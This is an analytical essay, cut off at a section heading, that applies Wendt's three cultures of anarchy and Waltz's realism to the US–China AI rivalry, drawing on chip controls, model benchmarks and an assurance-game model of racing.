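# Cultures of anarchy and the US–China AI rivalry: is the rivalry socially constructed?

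## Anarchy, self-help and what "socially constructed" means

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national strength. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and many American officials describe China's progress as a danger in itself. The Chinese government funds domestic chips and models. Would the two states compete this way regardless of what they believed about each other?

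In international relations theory, realism explains the conduct of states mainly by power, anarchy and uncertainty about others' intentions. A realist would expect something like the present contest between any two states this strong. Constructivism holds that shared ideas shape what states are, what they want and what power means to them. On that view, the same chips and AI models could have had quite different consequences between two governments that had learned to regard each other differently. The classic exchange in this dispute is between Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded structural realism, and Alexander Wendt, who replied to him in 1992.

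### Waltz's argument from anarchy

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Ships still sail, embassies still open, and most pairs of states are at peace on most days. But while a shopkeeper can take a supplier who breaks a contract to a court backed by police, a government has no such recourse when a neighbour breaks a treaty, least of all when that neighbour is a great power.

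Waltz assumes little else except that states want at least to survive. Some states may use force at any time, and nobody can be relied on to stop them, so each must look after its own security, a condition he calls self-help. He derives balancing from this condition, in which states build up their own strength or combine against any state strong enough to endanger them. Balancing can happen even if no state wants a balance of power, because states that neglect their defences lose ground and the others copy what has worked. Waltz compared this to a market, where even firms that aren't greedy by nature watch their costs, because firms that fail to do so go bankrupt.

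Waltz's argument is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on communism, democracy or the temper of particular leaders. It implies that when two powers are well ahead of all others and a technology affects both armies and economies, each will try not to fall behind, even if they like each other, because neither can count on the other to share the benefits or to refrain from exploiting a lead. Waltz claimed to explain only broad patterns that recur over centuries, however, not particular foreign policies. If he is right, we should expect the United States and China to compete over AI. His theory leaves largely open whether they do it through chip bans, spying or subsidies, and whether they can agree on safety rules in the meantime. The words "in this way" in the opening question therefore matter, because they refer to the form the competition takes.

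The security dilemma makes matters worse. When one state tries to make itself safer, it makes another less safe and prompts it to respond in kind. Suppose the American military trains an AI system to find flaws in software, meaning only to repair its own networks. The same system will also find flaws in Chinese networks. Chinese officials cannot tell which use the Americans intend, so they order a system of their own. American officials cannot tell what that system is for either, and they take it as a reason to build a better one. Both countries end up more exposed, even though each wanted only to protect itself.

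### Wendt's reply

In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) disputes Waltz's explanation of why world politics is competitive and based on self-help, but explicitly does not dispute that description of the present world. He argues that anarchy and the distribution of power predict very little by themselves, not even whether two states will be friends or enemies, or whether either will recognise the other's sovereignty. Canada and Cuba are both weak neighbours of the United States, but American military power means something different to each. Soviet missiles alarmed Washington in a way that British missiles did not. Wendt argues that explaining how states use their power also requires knowing how each state sees itself and the other, and that Waltz had relied on this without saying so.

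Wendt imagines a first meeting between two actors, ego and alter, to show that anarchy alone does not produce self-help. Each wants to survive and has some material strength, but neither has an inborn drive to conquer, and neither has ever injured the other. Wendt's realist says each should assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that mistakes can be fatal within any society too, and that society would be impossible if people acted only on worst cases. He argues that people act on probabilities, and that ego and alter have nothing to base these on before either has done anything.

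Then ego makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down its arms. Alter guesses what the gesture means, partly from how it looks and what effects it has, and partly from what alter would have meant by it. Alter responds, ego interprets the response, and both form tentative expectations about what the other will do next. Further rounds confirm some of these expectations and weaken others, until the two have fairly settled ideas of who they are to each other. Wendt illustrates this with a visit from aliens, a relationship that he says would not begin in a security dilemma. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as a threat. If a single ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, we would be watchful but would probably try to reassure them in turn.

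Self-help develops when repeated threatening gestures teach each party to distrust the other and to treat its own safety as separate from the other's. Wendt therefore calls self-help an institution, meaning a relatively stable set of identities and interests that the parties sustain by acting on it. Different gestures might have led to a different security system. His article describes a range of these systems, from those in which one state's gain is another's loss to those in which each state treats the safety of all as its own concern. He later reworked the idea into three cultures of anarchy, those of enemies, rivals and friends.

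Wendt concedes that a single predatory state may be enough to make the others arm or suffer, because no authority will protect them. But anarchy is then only a permissive cause, because it lets the predator's aggression succeed but does not produce it. The source of the predation also matters. If it comes wholly from within a state, for instance from its domestic politics, other states can only respond in kind until that state changes or falls. If it comes from past mistreatment by others, reassurance may still undo it. Much of the American argument about China concerns predation rather than structure. Someone who traces the rivalry to the character of the Chinese Communist Party is making a different argument from Waltz, who would expect rivalry with any government in Beijing.

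The story about aliens shows that hostility does not follow from anarchy by logic alone, but it does not show that peaceful understandings are likely to last. Wendt accepts that the conditions of a first meeting might be so harsh that only self-regarding states survive it, in which case realists would be right to treat self-help as fixed. Realists make this same argument and add that a friendly gesture is easy to fake. The story also describes a first meeting, whereas the United States and China fought each other in Korea and brought decades of dealings, good and bad, to the subject of AI.

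The technology is newer than the relationship, though. Wendt also says that when a situation has no precedent, actors must work out its meaning, and with it their interests, by analogy or from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reasons by analogy. The two chairmen begin with Huawei and ZTE network equipment and DJI drones, Chinese products that spread through America because they were cheap and that Washington moved against only later. They write that Chinese AI models are following the same pattern. The comparison may be a good one, and the chairmen have evidence about what the models can do. But someone had to decide to group the models with Huawei's radios rather than with, say, imported textbooks or free software, because no property of a model determines where it belongs.

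### What "socially constructed" claims

Wendt's title has become a slogan, but its meaning is unclear, and Fiammenghi later wrote an article on what it means and whether it is sound. Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "socially constructed". Constructivists like Wendt don't use it to mean that a thing is imaginary, or that we could get rid of it by thinking differently, though it often suggests this in ordinary talk.

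A banknote buys bread because people expect others to accept it, and if everyone lost that expectation the note would buy nothing. Money is still real, because one person who stops believing in it does not abolish it. Wendt argues that institutions in general exist only through what people collectively know, but that each individual meets them as hard facts, often coercive ones. The same holds for enmity. Wendt remarks that if the United States and the Soviet Union decided they were no longer enemies, the cold war was over. But both had to decide it, and for forty years no single official could have ended it by a change of heart. Wendt concedes that a security dilemma, once established, may be hard to change.

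A socially constructed thing can also rest on material facts. A border often follows a river, which nobody constructed. People did construct the rule that travellers need papers to cross it, and they enforce that rule with physical guards and fences. In AI, the speed of a chip and the ability of a model to break into a network are material facts like the river, and they don't depend on anyone's beliefs. The constructivist claim is about how the two governments interpret such facts, for instance whether they see a Chinese model six months behind the best American one as a threat, a commercial nuisance or a welcome second supplier. A realist can accept that governments must interpret the facts and still hold that anarchy leaves only a narrow range of prudent interpretations. The two camps mainly disagree about how narrow that range is, which makes their dispute one of degree more often than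 either admits.

When judging evidence, it also matters whether ideas cause a hostile act or constitute it, meaning that they make it count as hostile. A quarrel over a border may cause a soldier to march across, but his march is an invasion only because the border exists. Wendt thought his fellow constructivists paid too little attention to this difference, and it is easy to overlook in arguments about China.

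The two claims need different tests. To show that American beliefs about China caused a restriction on chips, a researcher would need to find that the beliefs came first, that officials acted on them, and that they would probably have acted otherwise without them. Hostile speeches are not enough evidence, since officials may use them to defend a policy they had chosen on grounds of power. To show that beliefs constitute a threat, a researcher would compare how Washington sees the same act by different countries. If a London company released a powerful model for anyone to download and Washington did not see an attempt to create dependence, then the meaning of such a release would depend on who made it, as with the British and Soviet missiles. The comparison would not show whether the difference in meaning was justified, as it could be, since Washington had sound reasons for fearing Soviet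 missiles more.

The two claims also soon become linked in practice. Once officials count an act as hostile, they have a reason to retaliate. The retaliation has its own effects, and the other side must then interpret it.

### The balance in December 2026

As of December 2026 American companies lead in both models and chips, and their lead in models is a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale, found that from 2023 to about the start of 2026 every frontier model came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In the spring CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China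 just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though CAISI and its British counterpart found it well below them in cyber ability. By November the House Homeland Security Committee, which is a party to the dispute and was arguing for action, was warning that the US could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. A week later *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put at around 3 percent. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few points on a test can take months to make up, and a country may be close behind in coding and further back elsewhere. In chips, it is clearer that the United States leads than by how much. *Chinese AI labs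 are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said Chinese laboratories were catching up despite having less computing power because they used it more efficiently, while Ahmed listed export controls and China's still-maturing chip technology among the reasons they might slip back.

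## Wendt's three cultures: enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt's 1992 article only sketched the range of possible security systems. He developed it in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), where the chapter *Three cultures of anarchy* divides the range into Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian cultures. States treat one another as enemies in a Hobbesian culture, as rivals in a Lockean one and as friends in a Kantian one. Wendt adapted the names from the British scholar Martin Wight and uses them only as labels, so readers don't need to have read the three philosophers.

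Wendt uses "culture" to mean what states know in common about how to deal with one another. Enemies can share this knowledge too. Two governments that both know how to issue a threat, fight a war and arrange a surrender share a lot of it, even if they do nothing else together. Wendt thinks realists and many of their critics wrongly assumed that shared ideas go with cooperation, and so explained conflict by power and weapons instead.

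Wendt also treats a role as a position rather than a belief in a leader's head. He remarks that the presidency would continue regardless of what Bill Clinton, who was president when he wrote, thought about himself. Similarly, an American president who gets on well with his Chinese counterpart may find that Congress, US allies and Beijing still expect him to act as a rival.

The role also determines what weapons mean, as with the British and Soviet missiles. Technology sets what states can do to one another, and ideas mostly determine what they are likely to do. Wendt allows an exception for what he calls a "hotel fire", a situation so pressing that ideas hardly matter because everyone runs for the door whatever they believe. Realists who expect AI to override every political difference are in effect predicting this kind of situation.

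### The three roles

Wendt uses "enemy" more narrowly than most people do. An enemy does not recognise the other's right to exist as a free actor and sets no limit on violence against it. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falklands in 1982, but neither was trying to abolish the other, so they were not enemies in this sense. A state sees another as an enemy when it believes the other wants to take its life or liberty, rather than only some territory or a change in its behaviour.

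A state that sees another as an enemy will try to destroy or conquer it, even if the first state would rather be left alone. It plans for the worst case and cares little about the distant future, so it seldom returns a conciliatory gesture. It believes it knows the enemy's intentions and expects an attack as soon as the enemy can win, so it watches the balance of weapons closely. It may strike first, and in war it gives up any restraint that might put it at a disadvantage. Wendt accepts this realist description but thinks enmity, rather than anarchy, makes the balance of weapons important.

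Once enough states behave like this, each expects enmity from every other state, including states it has never met. War can break out at any time and has no limits. Strong states absorb weak ones. States balance against each other when they must, but these balances are hard to sustain and power tends to concentrate. Neutrality rarely lasts unless geography protects the neutral state, as it protected Switzerland in the Second World War. Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and has about 200 now. His historical examples are the Huns' attacks on Rome, the Mongol invasions and the European conquest of the Americas. In modern Europe he finds only relapses into this condition, under Napoleon and Hitler.

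Wendt applies the term "enemy" whether or not the fear is reasonable. He counts as enmity both the mortal threat the Nazis posed to the Jews and the supposed Jewish threat to Germany, which existed only in Nazi minds.

Rivals accept each other's sovereignty. They may still fight, even over borders, but each expects the other to let it survive as an independent state. Because falling somewhat behind will not be fatal, a rival can tolerate an arrangement from which the other gains more, and it can rely more on allies when its own strength is not enough. Wars may be as frequent as among enemies, but they rarely eliminate a state, and when a state does attempt a conquest, others tend to combine to undo it, as they did after Iraq seized Kuwait. Mutual acceptance of sovereignty also makes the balance of power steadier, and neutrality is a recognised status.

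Wendt's example is the system of sovereign states that Europeans founded in the seventeenth century and later spread across the world, partly through colonial conquests that were Hobbesian. He relies on the sociologist David Strang's finding that, since 1415, states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than states they did not recognise. Singapore and Monaco flourish even though they are weaker, relative to the great powers, than the Aztecs and Incas were. The comparison is suggestive but inconclusive, because Europeans may have withheld recognition from the peoples they already meant to conquer.

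Wendt also claims that Waltz had been describing rivals all along. Waltz compared world politics to a market, which works only because firms don't murder each other, and his states want security more than conquest and seldom die. If Wendt is right, both theorists would expect the United States and China to compete hard while recognising each other's sovereignty, so observing this does not favour either theorist.

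Wendt answers the realist advice to assume the worst by appealing to probabilities. He writes that it would be crazy for Norway and Sweden to treat each other as enemies because of a remote possibility. He is surely right about Norway and Sweden, but his answer is less helpful when two governments have large arsenals and a dispute over Taiwan, and the argument has to depend on how probable the danger is.

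Friends observe two rules. They settle their disputes without war or the threat of it, and they fight as a team if an outsider threatens any one of them. Both rules are necessary, since two countries might live in peace without caring what happens to each other. Friends also expect their friendship to last indefinitely. Allies may behave like friends for years, but they expect the alliance to end when the common threat does, and until then they watch each other's weapons. Friends regard each other's weapons as an asset to them all. The United States and Canada quarrel over fishing, trade and the environment, but Washington does not consider using its army to win.

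The North Atlantic states after 1945 are Wendt's main example of a culture of friends. He suggests that NATO began as an ordinary alliance and became something more lasting. He acknowledges that the Soviet threat may instead have only suppressed old rivalries among Western states, in which case they should return once the threat is gone. He was writing less than a decade after the Soviet collapse, too soon to tell with much confidence which explanation was right.

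### Why states follow a culture

The United States could conquer the Bahamas, and probably no state could stop it. Wendt thinks it doesn't because it has absorbed the norm of sovereignty so thoroughly that the option never comes up. He agrees that conquest would not be worthwhile, because it would damage America's reputation and trade already brings most of the benefits. But he doubts that this explains the restraint, since no official in Washington appears to have made the calculation.

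The example illustrates what he calls degrees of internalisation. At the first degree, a state follows a culture because others force it to. At the second, it has a choice and follows the culture because doing so serves its interests. At the third, it believes the culture is right and sees it as part of its identity. States can follow any of the three cultures for any of these reasons, which gives Wendt a grid of nine cells. He leaves the cells empty, but his discussion gives an example for each.

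| Why states comply | Enemies (Hobbesian) | Rivals (Lockean) | Friends (Kantian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force (first degree) | Peaceable states arm and attack because they fear destruction | Iraq gives up Kuwait because a coalition expels it | Hostile states keep the peace because nuclear war would ruin them |
| Self-interest (second degree) | States conquer because they expect someone else to do so otherwise | States respect borders because conquest would cost more than it brings | States defend one another for as long as the benefits exceed the costs |
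| Legitimacy (third degree) | States value the struggle and want the other to remain an enemy | The United States never considers taking the Bahamas | States regard one another's security as their own |

According to Wendt, scholars have mostly considered only the range from enmity imposed by force to friendship based on conviction. They treat conflict as evidence for theories of power and cooperation as evidence for theories of ideas. But fear of nuclear war could keep states at peace with hardly any shared conviction, and two states could fight because both believe in fighting. The intensity of hostility between the United States and China therefore does not by itself favour realism or constructivism.

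Wendt also concludes from the grid that deeply shared enmity is harder to leave than enmity imposed by force. This is nearly the opposite of the hope people tend to associate with constructivism, that what we made we can remake. If two states are enemies only because each fears the other's army, a change in the armies or the fears may release them. But once enmity has become part of how each state understands itself, both have a stake in continuing it and may do so after the danger has passed. Wendt adds that realists, who think shared ideas matter little, ought to be the ones who expect cultures to change easily.

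Wendt expects states to internalise a culture more deeply the longer they practise it. He also thinks a system that has reached rivalry is unlikely to return to enmity without a large outside shock, such as invasion or revolution, because states will fight hard to keep a right to sovereignty once they have it. A lead in AI large enough to make domination easy might well be another such shock.

The degrees are difficult to tell apart, since a state that complies out of fear may do the same things as one that complies out of conviction. Wendt finds one clue in how governments justify themselves. States that treat enmity as a matter of interest appeal to necessity, saying for instance that if they had not conquered a territory, a competitor would have. An American official who argues that the United States must build the most powerful AI because China otherwise will is making the same kind of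 appeal. The official implies that he or she would give up the race if China did. But people also plead necessity for things they want to do anyway, so testing this would require seeing how Washington behaved when restraint became safer or easier.

### Needing an enemy

Enmity at the third degree seems contradictory, because a state that tries to destroy its enemy cannot also need it. Wendt's answer is that in a stalemate, where neither side is strong enough to destroy the other, the struggle can last long enough for each to build its habits, interests and self-image around it. He then suggests three ways states may come to need each other as enemies, a condition known as adversary symbiosis.

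The most familiar involves groups that profit from arms spending. A long confrontation creates industries and military services that depend on it, and these lobby against cuts. Some scholars have argued that the American and Soviet militaries shared an interest in keeping the cold war going, because each gained by exaggerating the other's threat and by acting in ways that made that threat more real.

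There is a partial parallel in AI. Large technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation. Companies like these may gain contracts or lighter rules if Washington accepts the argument, though they may still be right about the threat. Wendt's mechanism also requires that the lobbying succeed and that the state come to depend on having the enemy. For a symbiosis, something similar must happen in Beijing.

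Solidarity at home is another possible reason. David Campbell, a scholar of American foreign policy, argued that leaders periodically invent or inflate foreign dangers because a common danger tells citizens who "we" are. Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology experiments that find people rate their own group above others to feel better about themselves. Wendt cautions that this bias does not amount to aggression, but leaders can draw on it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American party leaders who present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival and then cut back rules that might slow it down. The foreign danger thus becomes an argument in a domestic dispute over regulation. This is compatible with Campbell's argument, but politicians would do the same if they sincerely believed that rules would make America lose its lead.

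Wendt offers the last mechanism, projection, more tentatively. In Melanie Klein's psychoanalysis, people who cannot bear their own rage attribute it to someone else, provoke that person into acting it out, and then attack it in them. Howard Stein thought that Americans in the cold war had treated the Soviet Union as an unruly part of themselves. Wendt concedes that it is hard to say what projection would mean for a state or how anyone could refute it. For example, an American official who accuses China of seeking dominance in AI while seeking it himself may be projecting, or he may be correct because both governments want dominance.

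### How rivals could become friends

Wendt's account of change covers only how rivals become friends. Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, complained that Wendt never says how enemies become rivals. This is a serious gap for anyone who fears that the United States and China are drifting towards enmity and wants to know how they could return to rivalry.

As in the story of ego and alter, states learn who they are from how others treat them. A government may start helping another for entirely selfish reasons. If the other responds in kind and both continue, each gets used to acting as a partner and may eventually want what a partner wants. Wendt names four causes that could start this process or allow it to continue: interdependence, common fate, homogeneity and self-restraint.

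States, whether enemies or friends, are interdependent when the result for each depends on what the other chooses. Wendt builds on the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran a computer tournament of strategies for a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A strategy of answering each move in kind produced stable cooperation among selfish players that could not talk. Wendt adds that governments can talk, and can describe their situation as a shared one before either has acted. They can also change what they want, whereas the players' goals in Axelrod's tournament were fixed. But interdependence also leaves each state open to exploitation by the other.

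Common fate arises when a third party or an outside danger affects several states as a group, whether or not they have dealt with one another before. Wendt's example is the Native Americans, whom Europeans treated alike as savages although many of their nations had never met. People can share a fate without noticing it, and someone usually has to persuade them that they do, as Tecumseh had to when he travelled through the Ohio valley in the early nineteenth century urging the nations to unite. Wendt's modern examples are nuclear war and the loss of the ozone layer. An AI system that escaped every government's control would be another such danger, if Washington and Beijing both came to see it as one.

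Homogeneity means that states are alike, either as organisations or in their kind of government. It removes some causes of quarrel and makes it easier for states to see themselves as one group. Wendt thinks its effect is weak by itself. European monarchies resembled each other and fought for centuries, and Arab states have shown little unity despite a common language and religion. States that become more alike may also hold more firmly to their remaining differences, and they have less reason to divide work between them.

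Self-restraint differs from the other three causes, which give states reasons to draw together but don't make it safe to do so. They increase the danger, because the closer a state comes to another, the more it stands to lose if the other takes advantage. A state will identify with another only if it trusts the other not to absorb it. Restraint alone doesn't produce friendship, since two restrained states may simply ignore each other. But Wendt holds that restraint is necessary, and that any one of the other causes can produce friendship when combined with it.

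A government could learn in three ways that another will restrain itself. It may watch the other keep the rules for years without complaint. It may trust the other's domestic institutions, as democracies seem to trust each other. Or the other may bind itself by making a visible sacrifice without asking for one in return. Wendt's examples of self-binding include Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, and Ukraine's surrender of the nuclear weapons it inherited. Realists would now cite Ukraine as evidence for their own view, since Russia later invaded it. Wendt did say that self-binding makes sense only for a state that believes the sacrifice will not badly damage it, a condition that is hardest to meet where self-binding is most needed.

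*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes measures of this kind from the international relations literature and applies them to competition between states over powerful AI. It argues that restraint serves American interests because a preventive war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm. The argument does not depend on any benefit to America's adversaries. In Wendt's terms, this is restraint of the second degree. He would expect it to last only while it serves American interests, although he also thinks that habits formed for selfish reasons can outlast those reasons.

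The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) argues in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?") that AI strengthens traditional power politics but also ties the two countries together through supply chains, shared risks and communities of engineers. These ties are close to several of Wendt's causes, and what she calls "symbiotic competition" resembles rivalry with strong interdependence and some common fate. She also gives technical communities the role that Wendt assigns to unnamed "entrepreneurs" of ideas. She expects the ties between the countries to restrain conflict. Wendt would add that they do so only if each government trusts the other not to exploit its dependence.

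Suganami thought Wendt's causes plausible enough to justify historical case studies, but pointed out that they remain hypothetical sketches and hardly address unequal power or cultural difference. Both omissions matter for the US–China AI rivalry. A chip supplier and its customer depend on each other, but one of them may be able to stop the exchange with much less harm to itself. What one government does to show restraint may also mean something else to officials raised in a different political tradition.

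### What each culture would look like in AI policy

Wendt's definitions concern violence and sovereignty, and he wrote nothing in them about chips or models. They nonetheless imply different conduct in AI policy.

| Area of policy | Enemies | Rivals | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's progress in AI | A threat to national survival | A setback to match or limit | An addition to common strength |
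| Purpose of a lead | To disarm or dominate the other | To gain in trade, arms and bargaining | To protect both against outsiders |
| Chips and models | A ban on all useful trade, even at heavy cost to oneself | Bans on some items, sales of others, terms that change | Open trade between them and joint controls on outsiders |
| Military and cyber use | No accepted limits, and plans to strike or sabotage first | Spying and deterrence, with some agreed limits | Joint systems and no plans against each other |
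| Accidents and safety research | Each hides its accidents and exploits the other's | Narrow exchanges where both gain | Routine sharing, including of sensitive findings |
| Third countries | Must choose a side | May buy from both while each competes for them | Deal with the two as partners |
| Talks | A trick, or a way to gain time | Limited bargains that each side checks | Standing bodies that settle disputes |

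A race does not by itself make two countries enemies, since rivals also race, as do firms and universities. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the answer depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle. This is close to Wendt's distinction between enemies and rivals, although he would say that a race between rivals is still a race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a member of Congress speaks of an arms race with China, a phrase that fits either enemies or rivals. The phrase "national survival" is stronger evidence of enmity, provided that policy follows it.

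As of December 2026, the signs from American policy are mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites repeated loosening of American chip controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to sell its enemy the means of winning, though it might do so by mistake or because a company lobbied well. Still, selling some advanced chips while withholding others looks like rivalry.

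A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others, is harder to classify. Wendt counts threats to liberty as enmity, along with threats to life. A government seeking such an advantage may not want to abolish any other state, and may continue to recognise China legally, but if it succeeded, China would be free only as long as that government allowed it. Beijing could therefore reasonably regard a competitor's programme as an enemy's. The realist case against Wendt is strongest here, because sovereignty in his Lockean world protects weak states only while strong ones choose to respect it, and governments may doubt that strong states would still do so after such a large change in power.

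*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from that worry. It assumes self-help and adds that a state could use AI to dominate its rivals. Wendt would not deny that governments often reason this way, but he would ask whether each state already regards the other as capable of trying to enslave it. Without that belief, the paper's premises support arming but not expecting the worst.

The same conduct can also have different motives. Two governments might keep to the limited talks and partial bans in the middle column because they fear war, because they benefit from doing so, or because they accept each other as legitimate.

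### One pair of states and one technology

Wendt's theory describes a whole system of states. He holds that the present system is Lockean and that a few exceptions do not change it. Two states in a system of two hundred could become friends without changing its culture. Saying that the United States and China are "in a Hobbesian culture" over AI would therefore misuse his terms, because a culture in his sense belongs to the whole system rather than to a pair of states within it.

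The typology can still be used for a single pair, with some care. Wendt himself often discusses pairs, and he names North and South Korea as an exceptional case of enmity in a world of rivals. He also allows that a region may have its own culture. He makes an exception to his arithmetic about two members in two hundred, because others might follow the two if they were the only superpowers. The relationship between the United States and China could thus affect the system more than most. But the system's culture also influences the pair. If the two show restraint, the reason may simply be the general expectation that states do not conquer one another, rather than anything they have learned about each other.

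Wendt's roles are hard to apply to a single technology because they concern the use of violence between whole states. A government can treat China more harshly over chips than over soybeans, but it cannot accept China's right to exist in one trade and deny it in the other. AI policy is therefore evidence about the overall role, though it may be skewed, since the officials who handle advanced chips spend their days thinking about what an adversary could do with them. *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism", 2025), a Chinese paper, proposes classifying AI relations by the character of their risks instead. It argues that competition and cooperation mix in ways that a simple scale between them cannot capture, and that scholars and policymakers still lack a framework for comparing such relations systematically. This approach suits a technology with many uses better than Wendt's roles do, but it does not capture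 whether each state believes the other will let it live, as his roles were meant to.

Little published work applies the three cultures to AI. The closest is probably the Modern War Institute's *Sticks and Stones*, which uses Wendt to discuss American and Chinese rhetoric in general. It argues that by calling China a "pacing threat" and a "rival", American speeches and documents make competition the norm and help construct an antagonist. This use of Wendt is reasonable up to a point, but "rival" is a fairly reassuring word in his vocabulary, because a state that really treated China as a rival would accept its sovereignty and limit its own violence.

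*Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (Ndzendze and Marwala, 2023) surveys the whole field and gives realism and liberalism a chapter each, while constructivism shares one with postcolonialism, feminism and green theory. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews how writers justify the comparison with the cold war and how to challenge it. He and Heeks object that a story with two players leaves out everyone else, and they ask for research on the AI strategies of third countries, including those of the global South. Third countries also matter to Wendt's scheme, in which a state's freedom to stay neutral is one difference between a world of rivals and a world of enemies.

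## How a belief in rivalry can make itself true, and why realists doubt it

Wendt relies on the self-fulfilling prophecy to explain how two states come to hold the roles of enemy, rival or friend. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false or unsettled at first, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In the usual example, a rumour persuades depositors that a sound bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money and the bank fails.

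Wendt applies this idea to states in a modest claim and a much bolder one. The modest claim is that a government that wrongly takes another state to be hostile may make it hostile. Many realists could accept this, since the security dilemma works in a similar way. The bolder claim is that "realism is a self-fulfilling prophecy", because governments that follow realist advice help to create the insecurity they are arming against. In this case, the harmful belief is a general theory of how states behave, which officials can apply to any country that is growing stronger. Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the bolder one. If American officials provoked a race by misreading one Chinese programme, we would still know little about whether anarchy generally makes states compete.

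### The cycle step by step

Wendt's diagram of the process follows the first meeting of ego and alter but starts a little earlier, with an event that requires state A to act. A acts only after deciding what kind of situation it is in. State B then interprets the act and responds.

Suppose the American air force hires an AI company to help plan its operations. Chinese officials already regard the United States as a likely opponent, so they conclude that the air force is preparing for a war over Taiwan, and they set up a secret laboratory of their own. American analysts discover it. A secret British laboratory would hardly trouble them, but they take this one to mean that China is planning a surprise, and the air force gets more money. Nobody has lied or wanted a conflict, and each conclusion was sensible for people who already half believed it.

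Beliefs affect the cycle both when A defines the situation and when B interprets A's act. A mistake at either point can survive because the next act seems to confirm it. Wendt calls this mechanism reinforcement. The same thing probably happens inside each government, where officials who predicted hostility gain credibility when it arrives and those who advised patience find it harder to get others to listen.

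Expectations about particular moves become fixed roles with repetition. A government that others have long treated as a threat may begin to plan and recruit like one, and its opponent may come to see containing it as part of its own national purpose.

Wendt later argued that culture in general works like this. Drivers stop at a red light because they expect the cross traffic to go on green, and every uneventful crossing confirms the expectation. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to be hostile, acted on that expectation and so kept confirming it. But the belief about red lights is already true when a driver learns it, and an American who believed in 1960 that the Soviet Union was an enemy was probably right too. The theory is therefore better at explaining why hostility lasts than why it begins. To show that a belief made itself true, a historian has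 to start from a time when it was still false or unsettled.

### An example with numbers

A simple game helps show when a belief about the other side matters. The United States and China each choose whether to race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are illustrative, and Wendt gives none. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

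| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 for each | US 0, China 3 |
| **United States races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 for each |

Each country does best if both hold back, because they save money and have time to make their systems safe. A country that races alone gets a lead, but it spends more and runs a greater risk of an accident. The worst result for a country is to hold back while the other races.

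Suppose the American government thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. If the United States also holds back, its expected payoff is 4*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds. So the American government can want restraint, know that mutual restraint would be best for everyone, and still race because it is only 60 percent confident that China will hold back.

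Suppose the United States starts out 80 percent confident that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. After an intelligence assessment that China may well be racing already, its confidence falls to 50 percent. Holding back is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races, even though neither country has gained or lost any chips.

Suppose China was also 80 percent confident and would have held back. Once it sees the Americans racing, it gets 0 if it holds back and 2 if it races, so it races too. American officials then see the behavior the assessment led them to expect. The assessment was false when it was written but has since become true, and both countries get 2 instead of the 4 they could have had.

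Once both countries are racing, each can truthfully say that it is responding to the other. An investigator would find the same situation if China had meant to race from the beginning. Only the order of events, or documents showing what Beijing had planned before the United States acted, could distinguish the two histories.

Publicity can speed this up. If Beijing learns that American confidence has fallen below two-thirds, it can predict that the United States will race before it happens. American officials who privately disbelieve the assessment might still race if they think Beijing expects them to believe it and will race in response.

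Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The game changes if the prize for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. The United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back, and China would reason in the same way. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up worse off than if they had both held back, even though neither has misjudged the other. They would race whether they saw each other as hostile or friendly.

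The first game turns into the second gradually as the prize grows. With a prize of 3.5, a government must be 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back before holding back is as good as racing. With a prize of 4, the two choices are equally good only if the government is certain. A constructivist who thinks that beliefs brought on the AI race must therefore also think that the prize is small enough for beliefs to matter.

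Unlike players in the game, real governments can race a little or a lot, and they can usually choose again after seeing what the other has done. Repetition makes cooperation easier, as in Axelrod's tournament, because a country that cheats can expect punishment. But it helps much less if the first country to succeed might gain so much that there is no second round.

### How states might stop

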